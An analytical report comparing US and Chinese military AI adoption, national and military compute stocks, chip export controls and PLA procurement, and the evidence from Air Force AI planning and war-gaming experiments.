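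The PLA's command culture may be its hardest problem. The PLA's own writers use the phrase "five incapables" for things many officers do badly: judging a situation, understanding their superiors' intent, making operational decisions, deploying forces and handling surprises. Probasco and colleagues think this is one reason the PLA wants AI to support decisions. Meia Nouwens adds in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that the PLA may also see AI in command as a way around disloyal officers.

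But if leaders don't trust an officer's judgement, they may not let that officer act on a machine's advice either. Bresnick warns in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that centralised decision-making could limit what the PLA gets from these tools. If a model drafts an order in one minute and approval from above takes three hours, a faster model saves almost no time. Beijing could solve this by letting the software make more decisions itself, but that would mean trusting systems whose reliability Chinese experts have doubted.

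### The Pentagon's thirty-day order

The Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now calls itself, issued a memo on 9 January that aimed to speed up its adoption of AI. Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department's AI office to work with companies to get the latest models to the forces within thirty days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive requirements not set by statute. Officials who refuse the AI office's requests for data must justify the refusal within seven days.

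The memo was the department's third AI strategy in as little as four years, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). The frequent revisions may reflect how fast AI is changing, or they may mean that the earlier strategies didn't produce enough.

Adoption has spread. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported in early July that the department's portal for commercial AI had almost 1.7 million users. The department has about three million civilian and military staff, so more than half had used it. But the user count doesn't show how many officers used it to plan operations rather than for routine tasks such as editing emails.

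Speed has been harder. In mid-June, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported that ChatGPT was due on the portal early the next month. It arrived on 31 August after months of security testing, and only for unclassified work, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). This is indirect evidence about the thirty-day goal, since adding a new supplier probably takes longer than updating a model from an existing one. Still, a delay of nearly two months on an unclassified system doesn't suggest that thirty days will be easy on a secret one.

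The department can also lose access to a leading model through a dispute with the company that makes it. The Cipher Brief reports that Anthropic was the first company to put such a model on classified American networks. When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A large national stock of compute is less useful to a military if it can't agree on terms with the companies that run that compute.

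The US military is also short of people with AI skills. Officers the US Army trains in AI at Carnegie Mellon University spend about four years on graduate study and a technical posting. Dotterrer explains that by the time they return, they have nearly missed the period for completing the command assignments and courses needed for promotion. The Army created a separate career track for AI officers in December 2025, which might fix this, but it is too recent to judge. Private companies also offer six- and seven-figure salaries for the same skills. Hegseth's memo authorised special hiring and pay powers and gave each part of the department 60 days to produce a plan for recruiting and developing AI staff.

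The United States has an advantage in experience. Hegseth's memo lists two decades of operational data among American strengths, and American officers have run campaigns with modern software. Much of that data comes from wars against insurgents, who had no navy, so its value in a fight over the Taiwan Strait is uncertain, though it is probably better than having none.

Neither military is clearly faster overall at fielding AI. China appears good at ordering commercial prototypes, while the United States has more experience of using software in war and a less centralised command. There is no comparable public measure of how long each takes to put the same kind of model into regular military use, and Dotterrer's argument depends most on that measure.

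### Fielding also takes compute

People who put compute first can fairly reply that adapting, testing and running a model all use chips. Dotterrer concedes this, writing that "every organization still needs its own kitchen" even if the recipe is free. Engineers have to fine-tune a general model for a military job, shrink it to fit the computer on a ship or drone, and run it through thousands of test cases. They must repeat much of this when a new model comes out. In his memo, Hegseth accordingly promises substantial spending on compute "from datacenters to the edge".

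Chinese evidence also suggests that compute matters. Some of the Chinese authors Bresnick reviewed blamed a lack of compute for weaknesses in combining data from different sensors. Probasco and colleagues stress adoption, but they also think looser export controls on American chips would make it easier for the PLA to develop and deploy AI. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026) used PLA procurement documents to argue for restricting that access.

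Extra compute speeds up fielding more when computing causes more of the delay. Suppose a command needs sixty days to bring in a new model: ten for computing and fifty for security reviews, contracts and training. Ten times as many chips would cut computing to one day and the total to 51. Halving the other work instead would cut the total to 35. But if reforms had already reduced that other work to five days, the total would be fifteen, and ten times as many chips would cut it to six. A compute lead is therefore more useful to a military that has already shortened its reviews, contracting and training.

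### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept that an army needs compute and that compute alone isn't enough. They disagree about whether a lead in models can last only a few months, as now, or the year or two that Anthropic thinks possible. Fielding speed can easily matter more than a lead of a few months, but it is much less likely to outweigh one of a year or two.

They also disagree about whether AI will remove the obstacles to its own use. A good enough model might write the software that connects it to old military systems, test that software and train the staff. Adoption would then need fewer scarce engineers and more compute, and armies might change faster than Horowitz's and Ding's historical cases suggest. The sceptical answer is that a model can do the engineering but can't give itself permission to use secret data or make a general trust a captain.​

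The length of the war would affect whether computing mattered more than fielding, weapons and distance. In a war of a few weeks, both sides would fight mostly with the tools, missiles and trained people they had on the first day, so chips that could produce a better model months later would hardly matter. In a war of a year or more, each side would keep adapting its models to the other's latest moves. More compute would speed this up, which would help as long as factories kept replacing missiles and the new models could still reach the forces that needed them.

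## How large the American lead is and how much reaches the armed forces

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, by the best current estimate. Companies own most of the chips in both countries and use them for commercial work, and neither government publishes how much compute its armed forces can use. The American armed forces' lead in compute could therefore be much smaller, or not exist at all.

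### Counting the national lead

Published measures of the lead disagree widely.

| What the measure counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres of all kinds | about 4,000 | about 400 | 10 to 1 |
| AI compute added since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Computing power, as estimated by a Chinese institute | 31% | 39% | 0.8 to 1 |

Counting buildings is the crudest method. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, over a third more than the usual figure of about 4,000, so the total depends on what a list includes. Many data centres host websites or company records and contain few AI chips. Counting buildings also gives Colossus 2, with its 1.11 million H100-equivalents, the same weight as a data centre that handles a regional bank's accounts.

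Analysts can instead add up the AI clusters they know about. By that count, the United States had about three-quarters of the world total in 2025. But Chinese operators disclose much less than American ones, so this share probably exaggerates the American lead. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

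Epoch AI has since made an estimate that doesn't depend on finding the buildings, using customs records to follow AI chips to their destinations and adding the chips that countries make for themselves. The result, published on 27 October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, was a 72% share for the United States and about 10% for China. Dan Wang, a writer on China's economy, also puts the ratio at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026). *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one.

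The difference between seven and nine is small compared with the uncertainty about smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. Stanford HAI puts the world's stock at 17.1 million, so China would have about 12% of it, reasonably close to the customs-based figure. China's total would be about 1.6 million at the bottom of the smuggling range and 2.9 million at the top. If the United States has 72% of the world's stock, or 12.3 million, the ratio is somewhere between four to one and eight to one. This is only a rough check because the dates of these estimates don't match exactly.

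The Chinese institute's estimate is hard to reconcile with any of this. A total can favour China if it counts every machine at its rated capacity, including old chips and data halls that are not yet full. In the Horinger New Area, a data-centre district in Inner Mongolia, reported occupancy is about 76%, so roughly a quarter of the racks are empty. Estimates also go out of date quickly. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, so a two-year-old estimate describes a stock about a tenth of today's size. The customs-based figure is the better guide for comparing usable AI chips.

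But Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in other countries, and American companies own chips abroad, so a chip's location doesn't determine who can use it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes a separate effort to count chips by owner. In a war, Washington could press foreign providers to stop renting chips to Chinese customers, so the number of chips on its own soil is probably the most relevant figure for China. The United States could keep using its chips in friendly countries unless somebody attacked them.

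### What could shrink the lead

Looser US export controls could shrink the lead fastest. In December 2025 the Trump administration made it possible for Nvidia to get licences to sell its H200 chip to China, with the US government taking a share of the revenue. The H200 has about the same processing power as an H100 but more and faster memory. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warned that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

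Exporting three million H200s to China could halve the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei 880,000. If the United States gets 72% of Nvidia's output and China gets all of Huawei's, then starting from the stocks above, the United States would end 2026 with about 29 million and China with 2.9 million, a ratio of ten to one. The H200s would raise China's total to 5.9 million and reduce the ratio to about five to one. This calculation leaves out new smuggling and other companies' chips.

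A licence to sell chips doesn't guarantee their delivery, though. Beijing has told Chinese AI companies to limit their use of foreign chips, and American policy has since moved toward tighter controls. In January 2026 a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block such sales, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). At the end of May the administration announced that sellers need a licence to supply controlled chips to Chinese companies anywhere in the world.

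In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid a scandal that drew new attention to Megaspeed, an operator that rents Nvidia computing to Chinese customers. Investigators have looked into whether its chips reached China, which the company denies (Croucher, 2026, *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*). That month, Washington and American AI companies moved against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). If those moves work, they will remove much of the computing that Chinese developers have used to keep up.

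Huawei is unlikely to close the gap this decade. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 5.9 million, and Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, expects "millions" of Huawei chips this year, but even twice Epoch AI's number would leave Huawei below 8%. The immediate shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor that feeds it data. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China produced in 2028, it would reach only about 11%.

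Chinese factories also can't pack transistors as densely as Taiwan's, because export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. Huawei plans to get around this by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip made that way isn't due until 2030.

Huawei's chips are less far behind for running models than for training them. To generate an answer, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so its speed depends heavily on how fast the memory can deliver them. Huawei's Ascend 950DT moves 4 terabytes a second and costs perhaps $20,000. Nvidia's B300 moves 8 terabytes a second and costs about $40,000, so the two chips offer about the same memory speed per dollar. An army running finished models would therefore lose less by buying Chinese chips than a company training new models would. Supply is again a problem, since Epoch AI expects only about 320,000 950DT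 chips in 2026.

Chips are currently scarcer than electricity in China. The country generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, which is often given as the reason it will catch up. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of Colossus 2's, on 170 megawatts. That is about 480 per megawatt, against about 1,170 at Colossus 2, so China needs roughly two and a half times as much electricity for the same computing. At that rate, a Chinese site with a million H100-equivalents would draw about 2,100 megawatts. China could probably supply the power, but the site would need more chips than Huawei's entire output for 2026.

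Huawei can build quickly when it has chips. Crews began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the site grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. If China obtained several million H200s, its builders and power plants could become an advantage.

In the United States the obstacle is more often local opposition, the subject of Deptula's op-ed. Opposition slows new construction but doesn't remove chips already installed. If it kept half of the American share of Nvidia's 2026 output out of service for a year, the United States would still end the year with about 20 million H100-equivalents, seven times China's stock without the H200s. Companies might also move the blocked projects abroad, where they could be harder to protect, as Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Middle East showed.

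American AI companies also have more revenue to spend on the next generation of chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

### The gap between the best models

American companies lead their Chinese rivals by six to nine months, according to Wang's November 2026 article. Ahmed (2026) also puts the lead at up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Parekh thinks it has grown to nine months, up from three to six. Earlier estimates of three to seven months are consistent with some widening during 2026, but people measure the gap in too many ways for anyone to be sure.

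China has a seventh of the United States' compute, but its developers trail by only six to nine months. At the rate of efficiency gains that Dotterrer gives, a developer with a seventh of its rival's compute should trail by about 21 months. Chinese developers can put a large share of their chips into a few flagship models, as Heim expected, and they learn from American models through published research and distillation. If distillation explains most of the difference between the expected and actual gaps, the November measures should widen the actual gap well beyond nine months during 2027.

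### What the PLA asks for

The PLA's procurement notices are the best public evidence of what it wants to run. Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024. None were for major weapons systems, and many were for software to help sensors and commanders. The PLA wanted algorithms to identify and track objects in sonar data, for instance, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Some of the ocean-modelling projects involved so much data that the PLA issued separate requests for storage and computing. But recognising a submarine by its sound depends more on good recordings than on a large stock of chips.

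The PLA has also begun requesting systems based on commercial language models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, according to an April 2026 follow-up by McFaul and Bresnick of CSET. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek system that could translate, pick out key information, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images.

All of these jobs use models that a company has already paid to train. McFaul and Bresnick know of no Chinese government model better than those of the leading companies, so the PLA's best models come from commercial developers, many of which trained their models on American-designed chips. They conclude that restricting those developers' compute would eventually hold back the PLA. That seems right for future models, but the PLA could still use the ones that Chinese companies have already published.

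### What sixteen chips can do

In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which export controls ban from sale to China. It wanted to use them with two language models, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B, to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, presumably how objects appear to radar and heat sensors.

Sixteen chips are enough for this job, although the largest American sites have hundreds of thousands. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter takes up 140 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so each copy of the model needs two chips, which leaves 20 gigabytes for the text it is working on. Sixteen chips can therefore run eight copies, and each copy can answer several people at once. The 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes and fits on one chip.

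Engineers can also store the weights less precisely. At 8 bits per weight, the larger model shrinks to 70 gigabytes, so sixteen chips could hold up to sixteen copies, with little memory to spare. The lower precision usually reduces quality only slightly.

Sixteen chips are far too few to train a leading model. Using 100,000 chips for three months amounts to 25,000 chip-years of work, which would take sixteen chips more than 1,500 years. The laboratory could, however, adapt an existing model. By a common rule of thumb, fine-tuning all of a model's weights takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 1,120 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes. The laboratory may have had another use in mind, but it asked for about the smallest number of chips that could fully fine-tune the larger model.

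### Requests for restricted chips

Other PLA bodies have made many similar requests. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) drew on more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them list specific AI chips. Nvidia's A100, which Washington barred from sale to China in October 2022, appears in 177 records. The A800, a weaker version that Nvidia made to comply with the export rules, appears in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The buyers came from nearly every branch of the PLA, and the Cyberspace Force was the largest buyer among the service branches.

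WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, says in the title of its report that the PLA has been "acquiring" the chips, but the records don't establish that. Some document a supplier's agreement to deliver, but none document a delivery, according to The New York Times. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* also reports that the records don't show whether restricted chips reached the military. It would be surprising if none had, given how many chips smugglers have brought into China and how long the PLA kept requesting them. But a request isn't evidence that the PLA has a working computer, and the 540 records can't be added up to find how many chips it has.

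John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen study, thinks the controls slowed the PLA down without stopping it. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belongs to the Cyberspace Force, relisted some requests after failing to complete them. Buyers lowered their technical requirements and turned to new suppliers, from large distributors to shell companies with one employee. Costello estimates that the PLA took about a year to adapt.

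Some of the suppliers had links to Nvidia. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that about a fifth of Nvidia's partners in China had tried to supply the PLA, its affiliates or organisations on a US trade blacklist. Nvidia answered that any company can join its partner network and that members don't necessarily receive its products.

Nvidia also says the quantities are too small to matter. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA requested. He called the idea that China's military relies on a small number of Nvidia chips "silly" and said China has enough domestic chips for all its military needs, "with millions to spare".

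In the largest contract in the WireScreen study, the National University of Defense Technology awarded about $55 million for a cluster of 474 nodes, or linked servers. If each node held eight AI chips, a common arrangement, the cluster would have about 3,800, less than 4% of Rizzo's 100,000. The contract price is about $116,000 a node, which is low for eight leading Nvidia chips, so the cluster may be less powerful than one with 3,800 of those chips.

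Rizzo is probably right that the PLA couldn't train a leading model on the chips it has publicly requested. But a laboratory doesn't need 100,000 chips to run a model DeepSeek has already trained. And "millions to spare" is hard to believe when Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, which Chinese companies were also competing for. Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling to China, and WireScreen has one in drawing attention to its data.

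McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they can't tell from public tenders how extensively the PLA uses American chips. In many of the requests they read, the PLA specifies Chinese technology instead, and the published records omit classified purchases, which may well include the largest clusters. The tenders are evidence of what the PLA wants to do with AI, but not of how much compute it has.

The PLA can also rent chips. Its Joint Logistics Support Force awarded Paratera, a commercial provider, a contract worth about $2.8 million for computing time. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for 1.4 million hours, or about 160 chips running for a year. The amount is again small, but renting could grow quickly. The chips stay in a civilian data centre and the PLA sends its work over a network, so customs officers have no shipment to the military to stop. In a war, Beijing could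 presumably order such companies to put military work first. The PLA could then use up to a large part of China's national stock, however few chips it had bought.

### What American forces can use

A few companies hold most of the AI compute behind the American lead. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. American forces can use these companies' chips only through contracts, and only on networks approved for the data involved. The Pentagon doesn't publish a total for its own AI compute.

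The nearly 1.7 million users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI, may need few chips. If each user asked for ten 1,000-word answers a day, and each answer took about 1,300 tokens (the fragments of text that models produce), the total would be 22 billion tokens a day. If one chip produced 1,000 tokens a second across all its users, about 260 chips could do the work. Allowing five times as many chips for busy hours and ten times as much computing for models that reason before they answer raises the number to 13,000, or about 0.1% of the American stock. Software agents that work for hours on one task could use far more, but on these assumptions routine office use would take up very little of the national lead.

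The Maven Smart System is closer to combat and has fewer users. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in May 2025 that it had more than 20,000 users, and the number has probably grown since. Much of Maven's work is combining sensor data and recognising objects in images, so its number of users is a poor guide to how much compute it needs.

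Classified work has to run on separate computers. A cloud provider has to install chips in approved buildings, keep them off public networks and employ staff with security clearances. Amazon, which runs Secret and Top Secret cloud services for the government, announced in November 2025 that it would spend up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing for government customers. It planned to begin construction in 2026.

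At the efficiency of Colossus 2, 1.3 gigawatts would support about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three-quarters of China's estimated national stock at the end of 2025. Less than that will be available for secret military work, because the plan includes unclassified services and civilian agencies, and some of the power will go to ordinary servers. Much of the capacity will also take years to build. Still, if Amazon builds even a third of the planned capacity for defence and intelligence, American forces will have far more dedicated compute than appears in the PLA's tenders. This comparison is lopsided because it sets an American company's announced plans against the small part of Chinese purchasing that the PLA makes public.

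### When a company and the Pentagon disagree

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic shows that the military can lose access to private compute even when the hardware still works. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk over the company's restrictions on military use of its products. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using those products but gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out.

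The United States had as much computing power after the designation as before, and American companies still had the best models in the world. But the military could no longer count on one of those models, and its engineers had to replace it wherever they had built it into other software. After connecting a new model, engineers have to repeat their tests, because a prompt that works well with Claude may work badly with ChatGPT. Security officials may also have to approve the new system.

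The dispute is weaker evidence of what would happen in a war. The Pentagon had other suppliers when it chose to cut off Anthropic, and it might have chosen differently if it had needed the model to defend Taiwan. The Defense Production Act lets a president require companies to give defence orders priority, which would help Washington obtain computing time in an emergency. It is less clear that the law could force a company to retrain a model to do tasks the company had trained it to refuse.

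Chinese companies are probably less free to refuse the PLA. One objection to relying on the American lead, which Parrack considers, is that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. But China's chips are spread among many owners and include several incompatible designs, so engineers can't simply join them to train one large model. Running many separate copies of a finished model is much easier, because the copies don't have to exchange data.

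### From a national lead to a military one

The military lead equals the national lead multiplied by the American military's share of American compute and divided by the PLA's share of Chinese compute. Nobody outside the two governments knows these shares, and the governments may not know them either. The calculations below use invented shares and a national lead of 7.2 to 1.

| Share of US compute in military use | Share of Chinese compute in military use | Military ratio, US to China |
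|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 7.2 to 1 |
| 1% | 5% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.7 to 1 |
| 5% | 10% | 3.6 to 1 |

China would have more military compute than the United States if its armed forces used a share of national compute more than about seven times as large as the American share. That would be a big difference in peacetime, and the PLA's small published purchases don't suggest it. It is more plausible in the first weeks of a war, if Beijing took over commercial data centres while American officials were still negotiating contracts and security approvals. In a longer war, the United States would have time to raise its own share, and its larger total stock of compute would matter more.

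The size of each country's stock matters as well as the ratio between them. One per cent of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025 is about 20,000 H100-equivalents. If those chips had the memory of H100s, they could hold 10,000 copies of the 70-billion-parameter model that the PLA laboratory wanted to use. One per cent of the American stock could hold about 60,000. For translating intercepted messages, 10,000 copies may be more than the PLA needs, in which case the other 50,000 would add little for American forces. They would be more useful for tasks where more attempts keep improving the results, such as searching for flaws in software or weaknesses in a war plan.

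## Whether more compute gives better war games and plans

AI tools can produce some battle plans in seconds, while officers need a quarter of an hour. But a single plan seems to need so little computing that a country with a seventh of its rival's chips could probably run similar tools. A large compute lead would matter more for war games, where a staff might want to simulate millions of campaigns, but only if the simulated enemy behaves roughly like the real one.

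### How planners use computing

The oldest method is to simulate the same campaign many times. Missile hits and radar detections are partly random, so planners look at the spread of results rather than any one run. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. If a plan succeeds half the time, 100 runs estimate its success rate with a standard error of five percentage points, and 10,000 runs reduce that to half a point. Seven times as many runs, roughly what the American lead would allow, reduce it to about 0.2 points, which is probably too small an improvement to change a commander's plan.

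Simple simulations also need little computing power, so an individual can run them without a data centre. In *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?*, Chretien (2026), a retired US Army simulation officer, describes repeatedly running a game about supplying an army, with AI helping to write the code.

A staff can also have software search for a better plan. If each of ten units can do five things, there are almost ten million combinations for one turn. No program can try every combination over a whole campaign, so it has to learn which ones are worth trying, usually by playing against itself.

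Such searches used to need a great deal of computing, but they have recently become much cheaper. In Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces, an industrial research effort costing millions of dollars never produced a program that could beat the best humans. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained one for a few thousand dollars. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, one loss and four draws. One network learns which moves lead to wins by playing against itself, and a second learns to guess the hidden pieces. Before each move, the program plays out candidate moves against many such guesses.

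*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that reached superhuman play in a real-time strategy game with hidden information after seven days of training on four graphics processors. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes a superhuman program for fog-of-war chess that ran on consumer hardware. The PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s could probably have used them to train the Generals.io program in a couple of days.

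But these games have fixed rules, and a computer can simulate them perfectly, millions of times a second. Sokota and colleagues expect their method to work on problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Nobody has an accurate simulator of a war over Taiwan, and a country with ten times as many chips still wouldn't have one.

Unlike the older programs, language models can read a commander's guidance, suggest options in ordinary English, and play a staff officer or an enemy leader. They also need far more computing per game than a program that only moves pieces.

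### What the Air Force measured

The best public evidence on AI planning comes from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of US Air Force experiments. In each experiment, software developers build tools for one part of battle managers' work, which is to direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force then compares the results with what people produce unaided.

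In DASH-2, held in the summer of 2025, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that staff using traditional methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, some 400 times faster per option. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

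Accounts of the AI tools' accuracy differ in tone. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that the AI options "weren't necessarily completely viable". The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. According to the official account, the tools were about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true if the people also made many mistakes.

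Having many options helps less when some of them are wrong. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. According to the official account, one tool's recommendations were 70% valid before a correction that would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, 90 of the 300 would be faulty, and an officer who spent a minute on each option would need five hours to check them all. In practice, the officer would look at only the top few, so the quality of the ranking would matter much more than whether the tool had generated 300 options or 3,000.

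DASH-3, held in September 2025, set a harder task. American, Canadian and British personnel had to write whole courses of action for problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting Navy ship. They took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The best tool scored 97%, and AI systems could produce options in under a minute, Henley reports for the Air Force in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

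Even if the crews wrote only 25 options, chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The conditions of the experiment probably explain more of it. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*) that the organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no background in electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual data and networks. The makers of the winning tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so that their software could process it.

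The Air Force also compared its best tool with people's typical performance. A fairer comparison would set the best tool against the best crew, or the average tool against the average crew. Henley doesn't give the other tools' scores or say who judged the options and by what rules. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff added airfield closures and delays by hand. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for planners to use. According to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, writing courses of action is one of 13 steps to an executable plan in the Air Force's own model of the process, and the whole model covers more than 50 command decisions.

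These are reasons to doubt the size of the AI advantage, but probably not its existence. The crews had to absorb about 20 pages of new material and often forgot it under pressure. Real staffs also face unfamiliar problems under pressure, and software that can supply any missile's range would help them.

DASH provides much less evidence about the value of a compute lead. The official accounts don't give the computing power behind any tool, and the experiments compared people with AI rather than different amounts of computing power. A test of a lead's value would run the same tool with one, seven and fifty times as much computing power and score the plans, preferably against an opponent trying to make them fail. The tools' speeds allow a rough guess at how much computing power they needed. If a language model wrote ten options of 750 words in eight seconds, it would produce about 1,200 tokens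 a second, which one or two modern chips might manage. Some of the tools may have used ordinary optimisation software, which would probably need less.

### What a faster plan saves

If a strike takes six hours from choosing the target to checking the damage, and planning takes 16 minutes of that, software that eliminated the planning time would shorten the strike by about 4%. Approving the strike, loading weapons, flying to the target and getting pictures back would take as long as before. A force running such strikes back to back around the clock would complete about 4.2 a day instead of four.

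A faster computer gives a side even less advantage when its opponent also has AI. A tool 20 times faster than the staff would finish the planning in 48 seconds, and one 400 times faster would finish in about two, a difference of 46 seconds in six hours.

Planning can take up more of the cycle than this. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three AI tools that identified possible targets, matched weapons to them and wrote courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that one tasking had taken a team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tools the team could do five or six in that time, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). This is one officer's impression, and the Air Force was still analysing its data. If planning fell from 60 minutes to ten, the six-hour cycle would shrink by 14%. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with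 AI, Space Force integration* describes a later experiment with changing rules of engagement and more ambiguous problems, but gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

Minutes matter more when the target is about to leave. Suppose a missile launcher stays in one place for 20 minutes after a drone spots it, and a missile needs ten minutes to reach it. If planning takes 16 minutes, the missile arrives six minutes too late. If planning takes eight seconds, officers have nearly ten minutes to approve the strike and the missile still arrives in time. But a tool that took two minutes would also be fast enough, so an army with slower AI might lose nothing here, even though one without AI would lose a great deal.

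### War games in the United States and China

War games have taken much longer to prepare than plans. According to slides for *WarMatrix*, the U.S. Air Force's new war-gaming system, the old process took 12 to 18 months per game. The slides list computing speed among the barriers, along with databases, user interfaces and secrecy rules. Matthew Caffrey, a former chief of wargaming at the Air Force Research Laboratory, recalled that the big computer models were too slow to work out the results of four moves in a week, so panels of experts did it.

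The Air Force wants WarMatrix to run up to 10,000 times faster than real time, with every unit acting as an autonomous agent, according to Military Times' *US Air Force wants AI to power high speed wargaming* (2025). At that speed, a 30-day campaign would take a little over four minutes. One machine could run 1,000 campaigns in three days, and 1,000 machines could run them all in about four minutes. Extra computing would therefore help a staff that needed results quickly.

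The first game played on the system went more slowly. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) reports that in March 2026 more than 150 people spent two weeks on just over six moves, each representing 24 hours of war. The simulated war ran at about half the speed of a real one. People set the pace, not chips, because the game was meant for senior officers to argue about decisions while the software judged the results. The Air Force says that users cut the time for developing war games and operational plans by 70% to 80%, which would turn 18 months into four or five, but it hasn't published how it measured this. Its roadmap still lists amphibious, surface-ship, submarine and logistics work among the main development tasks, and a Taiwan game would need all of them.

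GenWar, a project at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in Maryland, relies more on language models. The models play advisers and enemy leaders, and translate a player's spoken intentions into commands for AFSIM, a government simulation that calculates the physics of each engagement. Players can go back a turn and try something else. APL hopes to run hundreds of games in days and look for patterns (Johns Hopkins APL, 2025). Kevin Mather, who heads the GenWar lab, said of the AI players, "We won't remotely claim that they're making optimal decisions". He expects them to give "70% to 80% solutions" that help people learn faster (Army Times, *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming*, 2025).

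Chinese researchers have reported higher speeds. According to Reuters in 2025, a team at Xi'an Technological University built a system on DeepSeek's models that assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job said to take human planners 48 hours. That is about 208 scenarios a second. At 1,000 tokens a second per chip, a language model would need about 27 chips to write 100 words about each scenario at that rate, or about 270 chips to write 1,000 words. A Chinese university or the PLA could obtain either number of chips.

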